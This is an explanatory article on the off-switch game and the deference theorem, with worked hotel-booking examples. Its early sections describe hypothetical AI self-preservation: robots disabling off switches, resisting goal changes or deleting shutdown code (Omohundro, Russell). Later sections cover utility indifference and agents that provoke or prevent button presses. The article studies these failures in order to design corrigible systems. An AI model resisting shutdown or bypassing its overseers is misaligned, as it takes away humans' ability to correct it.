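# The Off-Switch Game and Its Deference Result

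## The problem of a machine that resists being switched off

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a robot, a human, and a switch with which the human can turn the robot off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this model to study a question in AI safety: when does a robot that could disable its off switch have a reason to leave it working? The robot in the model aims only to do what is good for the human, but is unsure what that is. If the human correctly judges whether the robot's proposed action would be good for her, then proposing it and letting her decide is never worse for the robot than acting without asking or shutting itself down. If the robot also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her, letting her decide is strictly better than both.

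The idea of using an off switch as a safeguard goes back at least to a 1951 radio lecture, in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In the mid-2010s, AI researchers still disagreed about whether a capable machine would let anyone do this, mostly relying on informal arguments.

### Self-preservation without an instinct for it

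Some researchers saw no reason for a machine to resist shutdown unless its builders had programmed it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite as an example a 2015 interview with Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook. In the interview, published by Business Insider as *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, LeCun said it was a common misconception that a machine's emotions would resemble human ones. He argued that an AI need not have an instinct for self-preservation and will not have destructive drives unless people build them in.

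The contrary argument goes back to a March 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who used the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot that has been turned off plays no more games, so by its own standard, allowing the shutdown is a very bad move. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, concluded that the robot would act strongly to prevent it. Critics objected that this treats machines as if they were people, or that it holds only for creatures that evolved. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, replied with a conditional simple enough for a nine-year-old to follow. If the goal is good chess, and being off means no chess, then the robot should try to stay on. Survival here is an instrumental goal, one that matters only because it serves another goal. The same reasoning gives the robot a motive to gather resources, copy itself and resist changes to its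 goals. Omohundro allows exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thinks them irrelevant to most real systems.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, illustrated the problem with a robot told only to fetch coffee. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he wrote that such a robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, since it cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit him with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and in *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), he told a lecture audience it was the one thing to remember.

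The two camps disagree less than it seems. LeCun denies that machines will have a survival instinct, and Russell says the trait is neither innate nor put there by people. They still disagree about whether planning towards a goal is enough to produce the same behavior. The chess and coffee examples, which suggest that it is, are hard to rebut provided the machine chooses its actions by their predicted results, can foresee that somebody might press the switch, and has some means of interfering. A coffee maker with a timer meets none of these conditions. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) likewise concede in *Corrigibility* that getting a simple agent to stop at the press of a button is straightforward, and that trouble starts only with an agent capable of considering options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. For such an agent, a shutdown routine in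 the code is no protection by itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that if the rest of the program still searches for ways to make as many paperclips as possible, and the agent can edit its own code, it will find that deleting the routine is one of those ways.

### Utility, expected utility and belief

Making these arguments exact requires three concepts from decision theory. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. A belief is a probability distribution, which lists the possibilities and gives a probability for each. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities in the agent's belief. In decision theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

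Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to clear a pile of papers off a desk. If the papers are rubbish, clearing them is worth +4 to the owner; if she still needs them, it is worth −6. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot believes with probability 0.7 that they are rubbish. The expected utility of clearing them is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1, which is more than 0, so the robot clears them.

The coffee argument takes the same form. Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 10, no coffee is worth 0, and the robot estimates a 5 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 9.5 and disabling it has 10, so the robot disables the switch whenever the disutility of doing so is less than 0.5. The calculation gives no value to the robot's survival. It also leaves out the owner's reasons for pressing the switch, which are central to the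 off-switch game.

### Rewriting the goal

One remedy is to alter the utility function, the rule that assigns utilities to outcomes, so that the agent no longer gains anything by interfering. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, begins with a person who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A sufficiently capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

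Soares and colleagues formalized this idea. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they treat shutdown as the crudest case of correction. The shutdown problem is to design a utility function that makes an agent shut down on command without giving it a reason to prevent or provoke the command. In their model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed a button, and acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work and another that rewards stopping, and they need to combine the two.

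Applying the first function when the button stays unpressed and the second when somebody presses it does not work. Say the agent expects 10 from normal work. If a proper shutdown scores 2, the agent gains from any cheap trick that keeps the programmers away from the button. If shutdown scores 50, the agent gains from getting them to press it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose. Soares and colleagues therefore added a correction term to the shutdown score:

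correction = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody does)

With this term in place, both branches have the same expected utility whatever the agent does first, so the agent will not give up any utility, however small, to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down if the press comes, because by then the term is a constant and does not affect which final action is best.

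But the agent will not sacrifice anything to keep the switch working either. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery stop when the programmers press the button. It also plans as though the button will stay unpressed, which can lead it to arrange for the button to be pressed. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm to press its own button on tails, it expects 10, because the button now stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, and they concluded that the shutdown problem was still open.

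Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read the result as a limit on the whole approach, which at best makes the robot indifferent to its switch. They traced the limit to the earlier model's treatment of the switch press as an event with some probability, unrelated to whether the robot's plan is any good. If the robot leaves such a switch alone, its expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and from being off, which can never exceed the higher of the two. In *The Off Switch*, the slides for a 2016 talk, Hadfield-Menell drew the consequence for designers. Almost any fixed objective makes the robot either dangerous, because it prefers to stay on, or useless, because it prefers to be off. The designer needs a switch because she does not yet know which she will want.

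### Why doubt about the goal usually changes nothing

The alternative is to leave the robot unsure of its objective, which Soares and colleagues had considered and thought unpromising. They imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, trusting that they can voice dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain about the details of the programmers' formula, but the mistake is in the formula itself. The off-switch game does not refute this objection, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a robot that is uncertain about the right thing, which is how good its action really is for the human.

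There is also a standard mathematical reason to expect nothing from uncertainty. Researchers usually model planning as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move the agent from state to state with known probabilities, and a reward function that gives a score at each step. Suppose the agent is unsure which of two reward functions is the true one and gives the first a probability of p. Take any plan, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards it can expect under each function. The plan is then worth

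p × V₁ + (1 − p) × V₂

Because a total is a sum over steps, the agent could instead average the two rewards at each step, with the same weights, and add up the results. Both calculations give the same value for any given plan, so they pick the same best plan. An agent unsure among many reward functions therefore behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of their average. The robot at the desk, unsure whether clearing the desk is worth +4 or −6, makes the same choice as a robot certain that it is worth 1.

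The argument holds only if the agent cannot learn more about its reward function before it finishes acting. If a note on the pile of papers states whether the owner still needs them, a robot that reads it first clears the desk only when the papers are rubbish, and its expected utility rises from 1 to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. A robot that has replaced its belief about the reward with the average has no reason to read the note, because it values the action at 1 whatever the note contains.

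Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed that an off switch breaks the condition in the same way. If a person knows what she is doing, she presses the switch because the robot was about to do something bad for her. Her press therefore carries information about the objective, as the note does, while a lightning strike that disables the robot carries none. A robot that ignores this difference makes the same calculation as the coffee robot, and is likely to have an incentive either to protect itself or to switch itself off.

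### From a talk to a conference paper

Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the paper had two origins. One was the work on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The other was Russell's discussions of the dangers of AI with other researchers, who kept replying that one could always turn the machine off. In the slides of the 2016 talk, a fictional skeptic called Sarah makes that reply.

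Hadfield-Menell gave the talk on June 8, 2016, at MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*. Its full title described agents that were "corrigible, yet functional", and the slides contained an early form of the paper's theorems. That same month, Russell wrote in his magazine article that a robot unsure of human values benefits from being switched off, because it understands that the human will do so to prevent something contrary to those values. *The Off-Switch Game* appeared as a preprint in November 2016. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented it in February 2017 at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in San Francisco. The final version appeared that August in the main track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

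When Filan asked whether the paper had persuaded the skeptics, Hadfield-Menell answered, "Not really", and said this was more because they had moved on to other concerns than because the argument was weak. Hadfield-Menell cited a long blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks as a considered reply from the skeptics' side.

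## Setting up the game: players, moves, payoffs and beliefs

In game theory, a game specifies the players, their possible moves, the order of play, what each player knows, and a score for each possible outcome. The off-switch game has two players, a robot (R) and a human (H). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small abstract game that researchers use to study many real conflicts. Their game represents situations that may involve many people and machines, long interactions, deception or physical force. At the extreme, the two players could represent humanity and all its AI systems.

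The off-switch game is an assistance game. In such games, Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview with Filan (2021), both players pursue the human's goal, but only the human knows what it is, and the AI system has to learn about it by interacting with her. He regards assistance games primarily as a tool for analysis, and does not think that building current systems as solutions to them would by itself reduce the danger from advanced AI.

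Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives an example small enough to work through in full. A robot that works as Harriet's personal assistant is deciding whether to book her into an expensive hotel. It is unsure how much she will like the hotel and its price.

### One action, measured against "off"

The first step is to fix one candidate action, in this case the booking. The robot already has a hotel in mind and only has to decide whether to book it, ask about it or drop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also leaves out how the robot finds its proposal. Fixing the action lets the game study the robot's willingness to let somebody stop its plans separately from its skill at finding good ones.

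Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the utility of the outcome "robot off" to 0 "without loss of generality", because only differences between utilities affect a choice. Suppose Harriet's trip is worth 200 to her if the robot is off and 230 if it books the hotel. Subtracting 200 from both keeps the difference between them the same, with "off" at 0 and the booking at +30. The utility of the action, U, is therefore the value of the action minus the value of having the robot off.

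An outcome with a payoff of zero can still have value. In the version by Benavoli and colleagues, "off" pays whatever the status quo is worth to the human. In their example, a cook who knows a good risotto recipe hears a new one from the robot, and "off" means making the old risotto. For Russell, "off" means that the robot leaves the booking process altogether. U can therefore be negative for a pleasant hotel if Harriet would have been better off without the robot's help.

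### The robot's three moves and the human's two replies

The robot moves first and has three choices:

- **Act (a):** it carries out the action at once, bypassing the human.
- **Defer (w(a)):** it proposes the action and waits for the human's answer.
- **Switch itself off (s):** it shuts down without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues arrive at these moves by sorting everything a robot might do by whether it prevents the human from using the switch, leaves her free to use it, or shuts the robot down regardless. "Act" therefore covers cutting the wire to the switch and then booking the hotel, booking it before Harriet can intervene, and booking it without telling her. These treat Harriet very differently, but in each case the booking goes through and she gets U. The model also includes no penalty for disabling the switch. A penalty could only make acting less attractive, so leaving it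 out gives the robot the strongest case for bypassing the human.

The comparison needs the third move, doing nothing, although the paper includes it for completeness. If a robot that expected its action to do harm could only act or defer, deferring would look good merely because it sometimes prevented the harm. When the robot can also do nothing, deferring has to be better than that too.

The human makes a decision only if the robot defers. She can then let the action go ahead or press the off switch, but she cannot change the proposal or suggest another hotel. The model assumes that if she says yes, the robot carries out exactly the action it proposed. Nalisnick's lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, show this assumption in the game tree, where the robot has one more decision point after the human's yes, with only the proposed action leading out of it. Nalisnick lists the assumption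 among the model's limitations because it may be hard to enforce.

The game ends there. The robot moves once, so it cannot ask again, try a second hotel or first learn about Harriet's tastes some other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the simplest model whose qualitative results they expected to carry over to richer ones, and left games with several rounds to later work. A single round separates the robot's reason to accept a decision about this action from any reason to build trust or collect information for later.

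### The payoff table

Three moves and two replies make six combinations:

| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the action go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Defer, w(a) | 0 | U |
| Act, a | U | U |
| Switch itself off, s | 0 | 0 |

Each cell has one number instead of the usual one per player, because the robot's only aim is to maximize the human's payoff. If the hotel is worth −25 to Harriet, a completed booking is worth −25 to the robot too.

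The human's reply matters only in the top row, because in the bottom two the robot has already acted or shut down. The top row contains the same two payoffs the robot could get on its own, U by acting and 0 by shutting down. Russell anticipates the question of what good it does to ask Harriet when the robot could make either choice itself. Any benefit must come from who chooses between U and 0 and what that player knows.

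The payoffs in the top row also subtract nothing for the human's time or for the delay when the robot asks. Russell treats a deduction for Harriet's time as the first refinement to make. Benavoli and colleagues similarly begin by assuming that the human can send the robot information about her preferences without the message itself changing anybody's payoff. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk.

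Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the game cooperative because the players share a payoff. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, prefer to call it non-cooperative. They argue that the players can still conflict if they have different ideas about what is good for the human. For example, a robot that thinks she is too irrational to judge will not want to let her decide, even though it is trying to maximize her payoff. This affects how they represent a human who makes mistakes. In their version, the robot's payoffs are still the ones in the table.

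### What the human knows and the robot does not

The table contains the letter U instead of a number because the players have different information about its value. Game theorists model this by adding a fictional player called Nature, who moves at random before the others. In Wängberg and colleagues' order of play, Nature draws the value of U, the human sees it, and the robot then moves without having seen it.

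The robot's belief is its probability distribution over U. In the hotel example, the robot thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to +60 to Harriet, with all values equally likely. This means there is a 40 percent chance that she would be better off without the booking. The mean of the belief is +10, but replacing U with +10 in the table would be a mistake because Harriet knows the true value and will answer according to it.

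Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief matches the distribution from which Nature draws U. The robot is therefore uncertain but not misinformed, because over many such bookings U would fall below zero as often as the robot expects. However, the robot's choice depends only on its belief, so a robot with a badly mistaken belief would reason the same way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that even if Harriet knows what the booking is worth to her, she can give the robot only some information about her utility function in advance. She cannot write all of it down correctly, as happens when people give objectives to complex AI systems. A full statement would have to rank every hotel at every price, for every kind of trip. In the game she only has to judge one hotel at one price, which is much easier.

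Uncertainty about U can also come from missing facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly might still lack a key piece of information that she has. For example, a robot might know precisely how much Harriet dislikes noise but not know that builders are about to start work next door. The robot's belief is a distribution over a single number, U, so it covers uncertainty about both her preferences and the facts.

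The original paper assumes that some uncertainty remains after the human has communicated what she can. Benavoli and colleagues show one way this can happen. In their example, the robot learns how much butter a cook likes in her risotto from her choices between pairs of amounts. It starts with a probability distribution over possible taste curves and updates it after each choice. After 30 comparisons, the robot's average curve gave the same preferences as the true one but did not match it exactly. Comparisons reveal which amount she prefers but not by how much, so the robot cannot fully recover her utility from them.

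### The human's policy

What remains is to describe how the human answers. Her policy, written π(U), gives the probability that she lets the action go ahead at each possible value of U. A policy is a whole function, and it can take many shapes:

- A rational human has π(U) = 1 when U is zero or more, and π(U) = 0 when U is negative. Harriet allows a booking worth +5 to her and stops one worth −5. At exactly zero her answer makes no difference, and the paper has her allow it.
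- A human who approves every request without reading it has π(U) = 1 everywhere.
- A human who is usually right, but less reliable in close cases, might have π(U) = 0.95 at +50 and 0.6 at +5.

Describing the human this way lets one formula cover all of them, but it requires two assumptions. First, as Nalisnick notes, the human must have some idea of what the action would be worth if the robot carried it out, so the proposal has to tell Harriet enough about the hotel. Second, the robot must know her policy, though not the value of U she will apply it to, because otherwise it could not work out what to expect from asking.

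### The incentive to defer

The robot can now calculate the expected utility of each move. In the formulas below, E[…] means the average over the robot's belief.

Act: E[U]

Switch itself off: 0

Defer: E[π(U) × U]

For deferring, the robot takes each possible value of U and multiplies it by the probability that the human would allow an action of that value. If she presses the switch, the payoff is 0 and adds nothing. The robot then averages the results. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the better of the two other moves:

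Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

If Δ is positive, the robot does strictly better by deferring. If Δ is zero, deferring ties with the best alternative. If Δ is negative, the robot acts without asking when the mean of its belief is positive, and switches itself off when the mean is negative.

*The Off-Switch Game* describes Δ in its text as the difference in value between a and the next best option, which may lead readers to think that Δ measures the advantage of acting. The formula printed below that sentence compares deferring with the better of acting and switching off, and all the paper's results use the formula. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) correctly describes Δ as the expected utility of deferring minus that of the best action available right now.

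Because Δ compares deferring with whichever alternative is better, it is also the smaller of two separate gains:

Δ = min{E[−U × (1 − π(U))], E[U × π(U)]}

The first term is the gain from deferring rather than acting. These two moves have different results only when the human presses the switch, which happens with probability 1 − π(U) and prevents the payoff U. Deferring is then better than acting if U is negative and worse if U is positive. The second term is the gain from deferring rather than switching off. These moves have different results only when the human lets the action go ahead. Deferring is strictly optimal only if both gains are positive.

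### A switch that lightning presses

Everything so far has treated the human as a player who makes a decision. Suppose that her place is taken by a random event, such as lightning that may strike the robot while it waits. Let q be the probability that the action goes ahead. Since the lightning does not depend on U, the policy is the same number q at every value, and the expected utility of deferring is

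E[q × U] = q × E[U]

This is again a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and from switching off, so it cannot exceed the better of the two. In the hotel example with a 50 percent chance of a random press, deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while booking outright is worth 10, so Δ is −5 and the robot books without waiting.

Deferring to the same random switch is also worse than the best alternative when the robot is pessimistic about the hotel. If its belief ran from −60 to +40, with a mean of −10, deferring would be worth −5 and switching itself off would be worth 0, so Δ is −5 again. This case also shows why the formula compares deferring with the better of the two alternatives. Compared only with acting alone, which is worth −10, deferring would appear to gain 5, even though the robot would do better by shutting down.

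If presses of the off switch are unrelated to U, deferring can at best tie with the better of acting and switching off. It ties if the mean of U is zero, if the mean is positive and nobody ever presses the switch, or if the mean is negative and somebody always does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the argument for a robot that knows U. It extends to an uncertain robot, with the mean in place of the known value, because the presses are unrelated to U.

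A human who tends to press the button when the action is bad for her has a policy that changes with U, so her presses remove more of the bad outcomes than of the good ones. An automatic check that reliably stopped bad bookings would have the same policy as a rational human. If someone presses the button without looking at the proposal, the robot can treat the presses like lightning strikes, because they don't depend on U.

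### Two mistakes in setting up the game

The model should treat the human as a player whose choice depends on the booking, rather than as part of the robot's environment. Suppose a designer finds in the records that customers stop 40 percent of proposed bookings, and uses that figure as a fixed chance of a press. The figure may be accurate, and it matches how often the robot in the example should expect a rational Harriet to refuse. But a fixed chance makes deferring worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than the 10 from booking outright. Under the rational policy, Harriet presses just as often, but deferring is worth more than booking outright, so the model must record which bookings people stop as well as how many.

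The other mistake is to give the robot a payoff of its own. Suppose the robot, like the coffee robot, is scored only on finishing its task, with 1 for each completed booking and 0 otherwise. If Harriet is rational, the robot expects 0.6 from deferring and 1 from acting, so it bypasses her. Making it more uncertain about her tastes does not give it a reason to ask, because her utility doesn't affect its score and her refusal only loses it a booking.

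A smaller bonus causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If the robot receives U plus a commission of 5, then a hotel worth −3 to Harriet is worth +2 to the robot. She would stop the booking, and the robot would prefer that she couldn't. Every cell of the payoff table should therefore contain only the human's utility.

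## Solving the game when the human decides rationally

In the hotel example with a rational Harriet, the robot's belief is spread evenly from −40 to +60. Booking without asking is worth 10, the mean of that belief, and switching off is worth 0.

To value deferring, the robot splits its belief at zero, where a rational Harriet's answer changes from no to yes. It expects a yes with probability 0.6. The bookings she would allow are worth between 0 and 60, or 30 on average. A no leaves the robot off, with a payoff of 0. Deferring is therefore worth

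0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8, so the robot asks.

The extra 8 comes entirely from avoiding the bookings Harriet would have disliked. They make up 0.4 of the belief and are worth −20 on average, so they take 0.4 × 20 = 8 off the value of booking outright. Asking removes that loss and keeps all the good bookings. Without her, the robot would have to make a single choice between U and 0 to cover every value from −40 to +60, but Harriet knows the actual value when she chooses.

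### Other beliefs about the same hotel

A more confident robot gains less from asking. Neth works through a belief that runs from −10 to +90, so the robot is 90 percent sure the human will like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40. If the robot asks, it expects her to say yes with probability 0.9, and the bookings she allows are worth 45 on average, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The incentive to defer shrinks to 0.5, but the robot still asks.

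A pessimistic robot asks for a different reason, which is that Harriet may permit a good booking it would otherwise have abandoned. If its belief about the booking's value runs from −60 to +40, booking is worth −10 on average, and a robot that could not ask would drop the hotel. But there is a 40 percent chance that Harriet would like the hotel, and its average value in that case is 20. Deferring is therefore worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, against 0 for switching off.

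The robot gains nothing by asking if it already knows the answer. If its belief ranges from +10 to +70, Harriet is certain to say yes, so deferring and booking are both worth 40. If its belief ranges from −70 to −10, she is certain to say no, so deferring is worth 0, the same as switching off.

| Robot's belief about U | Act | Switch itself off | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
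| −10 to +90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −60 to +40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| +10 to +70 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| −70 to −10 | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Δ is never negative in the table, and it is zero only where the robot is sure whether the booking is good or bad for Harriet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that both patterns hold for every belief. Their first theorem has two parts:

1. If the human follows the rational policy, Δ is zero or more.
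2. If the robot also gives some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero, Δ is strictly positive.

They give the proof as a sketch of a few lines. The full argument needs only the payoff table and some facts about averages.

### Why deferring is never worse

The proof starts with a single value of U, as if the robot could see it:

- If U is positive, Harriet lets the action go ahead. Deferring pays U, the same as acting and more than switching off.
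- If U is negative, Harriet presses the switch. Deferring pays 0, the same as switching off and more than acting.
- If U is exactly zero, all three moves pay 0, whatever she answers.

Deferring always gives a payoff of max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. It is therefore never worse than acting, which has payoff U, or switching off, which has payoff 0.

The robot does not know U, so it compares averages. If one quantity is at least as large as another in every possible case, its average is at least as large too, because the average multiplies each case by a probability and probabilities are never negative. Two inequalities follow:

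E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U]

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0

A number that is at least as large as each of two others is at least as large as the bigger of them, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max{E[U], 0}

The left side is the expected utility of deferring, and the right side is that of the best alternative. Their difference, Δ, therefore cannot be negative, which proves the first part.

The two sides of the last inequality apply the same operations in a different order. On the right, the robot averages U over its belief and then chooses between acting and switching off. On the left, the human chooses for each value of U before the average is taken. The left side is at least as large because the human chooses knowing U, and this extra information cannot lower the average.

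The first step also proves more than the theorem states. For every value of U, deferring does at least as well as acting or switching off. If the hotel is worth +5 to Harriet, asking and booking both yield 5, and if it is worth −25, asking yields 0 while booking yields −25. If U can be either positive or negative, deferring to a rational human therefore weakly dominates both alternatives, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better.

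### The formula for the incentive

The second part of the theorem depends on the size of Δ, which is determined by two quantities. Let G be the expected gain from good actions, which is the probability that U is positive times the average of U when it is positive. Let L be the expected loss from bad actions, which is the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss when U is negative. In the original hotel example, G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

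The expected utility of each move is then short to write:

Act: G − L

Switch itself off: 0

Defer: G

Acting collects the good outcomes along with the bad ones, while deferring to a rational human collects only the good ones. The incentive to defer is

Δ = G − max{G − L, 0}

If G is larger than L, acting is the best alternative, and deferring beats it by L. If L is larger, switching off is the best alternative, and deferring beats it by G. In both cases the difference is the smaller of the two quantities:

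Δ = min{G, L}

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this formula in the theorem, writing G as E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0) and L as E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0). The vertical bar means "given that", and Pr stands for probability. The general formula for Δ becomes this one when π(U) is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones.

The formula gives the first and third rows of the table the same Δ. The belief from −60 to +40 is the mirror image of the one from −40 to +60, so G and L swap values and the smaller is 8 in both rows. An optimistic robot would otherwise have gone ahead, so it gains L from Harriet stopping the bad bookings. A pessimistic robot would otherwise have done nothing, so it gains G from Harriet letting the good ones through.

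The second part holds if G and L are both positive whenever the robot gives positive probability to each sign of U. If the robot gives positive probability to U being positive, it must give some positive probability p to U being larger than some positive number c. Otherwise it would give zero probability to U being above 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and these ranges together cover every positive value. The outcomes above c contribute at least p × c to G, and the other positive outcomes cannot reduce it, so G is positive. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that L is positive. Since Δ is the smaller of G and L, it is also positive, so deferring is strictly better than both other moves.

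The converse also holds. If the robot is sure that U is not negative, L is zero and deferring ties with acting. If it is sure that U is not positive, G is zero and deferring ties with switching off. So deferring to a rational human is strictly optimal exactly when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The robot has a strict reason to ask Harriet only if it is unsure whether the booking is better or worse for her than having the robot off. The robot with the belief from +10 to +70 does not know whether she will find the hotel tolerable or delightful, but it has no strict reason to ask, because it is sure the booking is better for her than having it off. A common summary, that a robot defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants, omits this condition.

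The converse also applies only to a robot whose sole payoff is the human's utility. A robot that knows U exactly might still accept shutdown for a bonus, but Soares and colleagues found that a large enough bonus leads it to provoke the shutdown.

### What a tie means for safety

A move is weakly optimal if it is at least as good as every other move, and strictly optimal if it is better than all of them. The first part of the theorem shows only that deferring is weakly optimal. For a robot with the belief from +10 to +70, deferring and booking without asking both have an expected value of 40, so both are weakly optimal.

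Maximizing expected utility does not settle what the robot does in a tie. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the agent a separate rule for choosing among equally good options. A designer could give the robot a rule to ask Harriet whenever asking ties for best. Without such a rule, a robot that books without asking her in a tie is as rational as one that asks.

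If the robot's belief is accurate, booking without asking does no harm, since Harriet would have approved every booking in the range. The danger is a belief that wrongly excludes bad outcomes. Suppose builders are about to start work next door and the hotel is really worth −25 to her. A robot that has ruled out any value below +10 sees no advantage in asking. If it books, she loses 25, which she could have avoided if the robot had asked her first.

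If asking reduces the payoff even slightly, a robot that would otherwise be indifferent between asking and not asking has a reason not to ask. Benavoli and colleagues analyzed a version of their game in which every message reduces the payoff and deferring takes one more message than the other moves. In that version, a robot with no uncertainty about the human's utility never defers, even to a rational human. They concluded that people who value the off switch should not penalize the robot for communicating with them.

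Suppose answering a question lowers Harriet's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever she answers. The robot then defers if that amount is smaller than Δ and bypasses her if it is larger. If the amount is 1, asking is still worth 17 in the original example, against 10 for booking, so the robot asks. In the example with the 90 percent confident robot, asking is worth 39.5 and booking 40, so the robot books.

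Some later statements of the result leave out the ties. In their signalling-game analysis, Benavoli and colleagues concluded that if the human is rational, the robot "will never disable the off-switch". Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, likewise write that the robot will always remain under human supervision. But for a robot certain of the human's utility, they proved only that neither other move is better than deferring. The stronger wording is accurate if the robot breaks ties in the human's favor, which the game does not require.

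If the robot's belief is a bell curve, as in the paper's plots, asking never ties with another option. A bell curve never quite reaches zero in either direction, so the robot always gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. But asking may be better by only a billionth of a unit, and a penalty of two billionths for asking would outweigh that.

### The human's answer as free information

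Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses, and expects to do better if the result might change its choice.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked a decade earlier why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that others had reached similar results before Good. Frank Ramsey proved one in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

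In the off-switch game, the free observation is the human's reply. A rational Harriet says yes if U is zero or more and no if it is negative, so the robot learns whether U is negative but not how much the booking is worth. We can therefore treat the hotel example as an instance of Good's theorem by splitting the robot's belief according to what she would answer. Each entry below is the probability of an answer times the average payoff given that answer.

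| Robot's choice | Harriet would say yes | Harriet would say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.4 × (−20) = −8 | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better choice for each answer | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A robot that does not know her answer has to pick one row and get the sum of its entries, which is at most 10. A robot that knows the answer can pick the better entry in each column, which gives 18. The philosopher Brian Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that Good's proof consists entirely of this comparison. The expected utilities of an informed and an uninformed decision differ only in whether the maximum over the available acts is taken before or after adding up over the possible results, and a sum of maximums can never be smaller than the maximum of the sums.

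Both theorems give a strict gain only when the agent might learn something that changes its choice. With the belief from +10 to +70, the robot is certain the human won't say no, so it books whether or not it asks and gains nothing by asking. Pettigrew summarizes Good's result as saying that taking free evidence is always rational, and is required when the agent thinks the evidence might make its present choice look wrong. Likewise, in the off-switch game, the robot may always ask a rational human, and must ask when it thinks her answer might overturn what it would have done alone.

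In Good's theorem, the agent observes something and then remains free to choose, but a robot that defers in the off-switch game hands the choice to the human. Neth points out that learning the human's answer before choosing and deferring to that answer can have different values if the answer might be wrong. With a rational human, the two have the same payoff. The robot expects 30 from booking after a yes and −20 after a no, so it would follow Harriet's answer even if it kept the choice.

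Good's theorem also guarantees an improvement only on average, while asking a rational human cannot turn out badly in any single case. Pettigrew gives an example of true information that leads to a worse result. You think that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7. You then learn, correctly, that it will not rain. Going out now has an expected utility of 10, so you go out, but it is windy and you get 6 instead of 8. What you learned left open whether going out was better than staying in. A rational Harriet's answer shows whether making the booking is better than not making it, so it cannot mislead the robot in this way.

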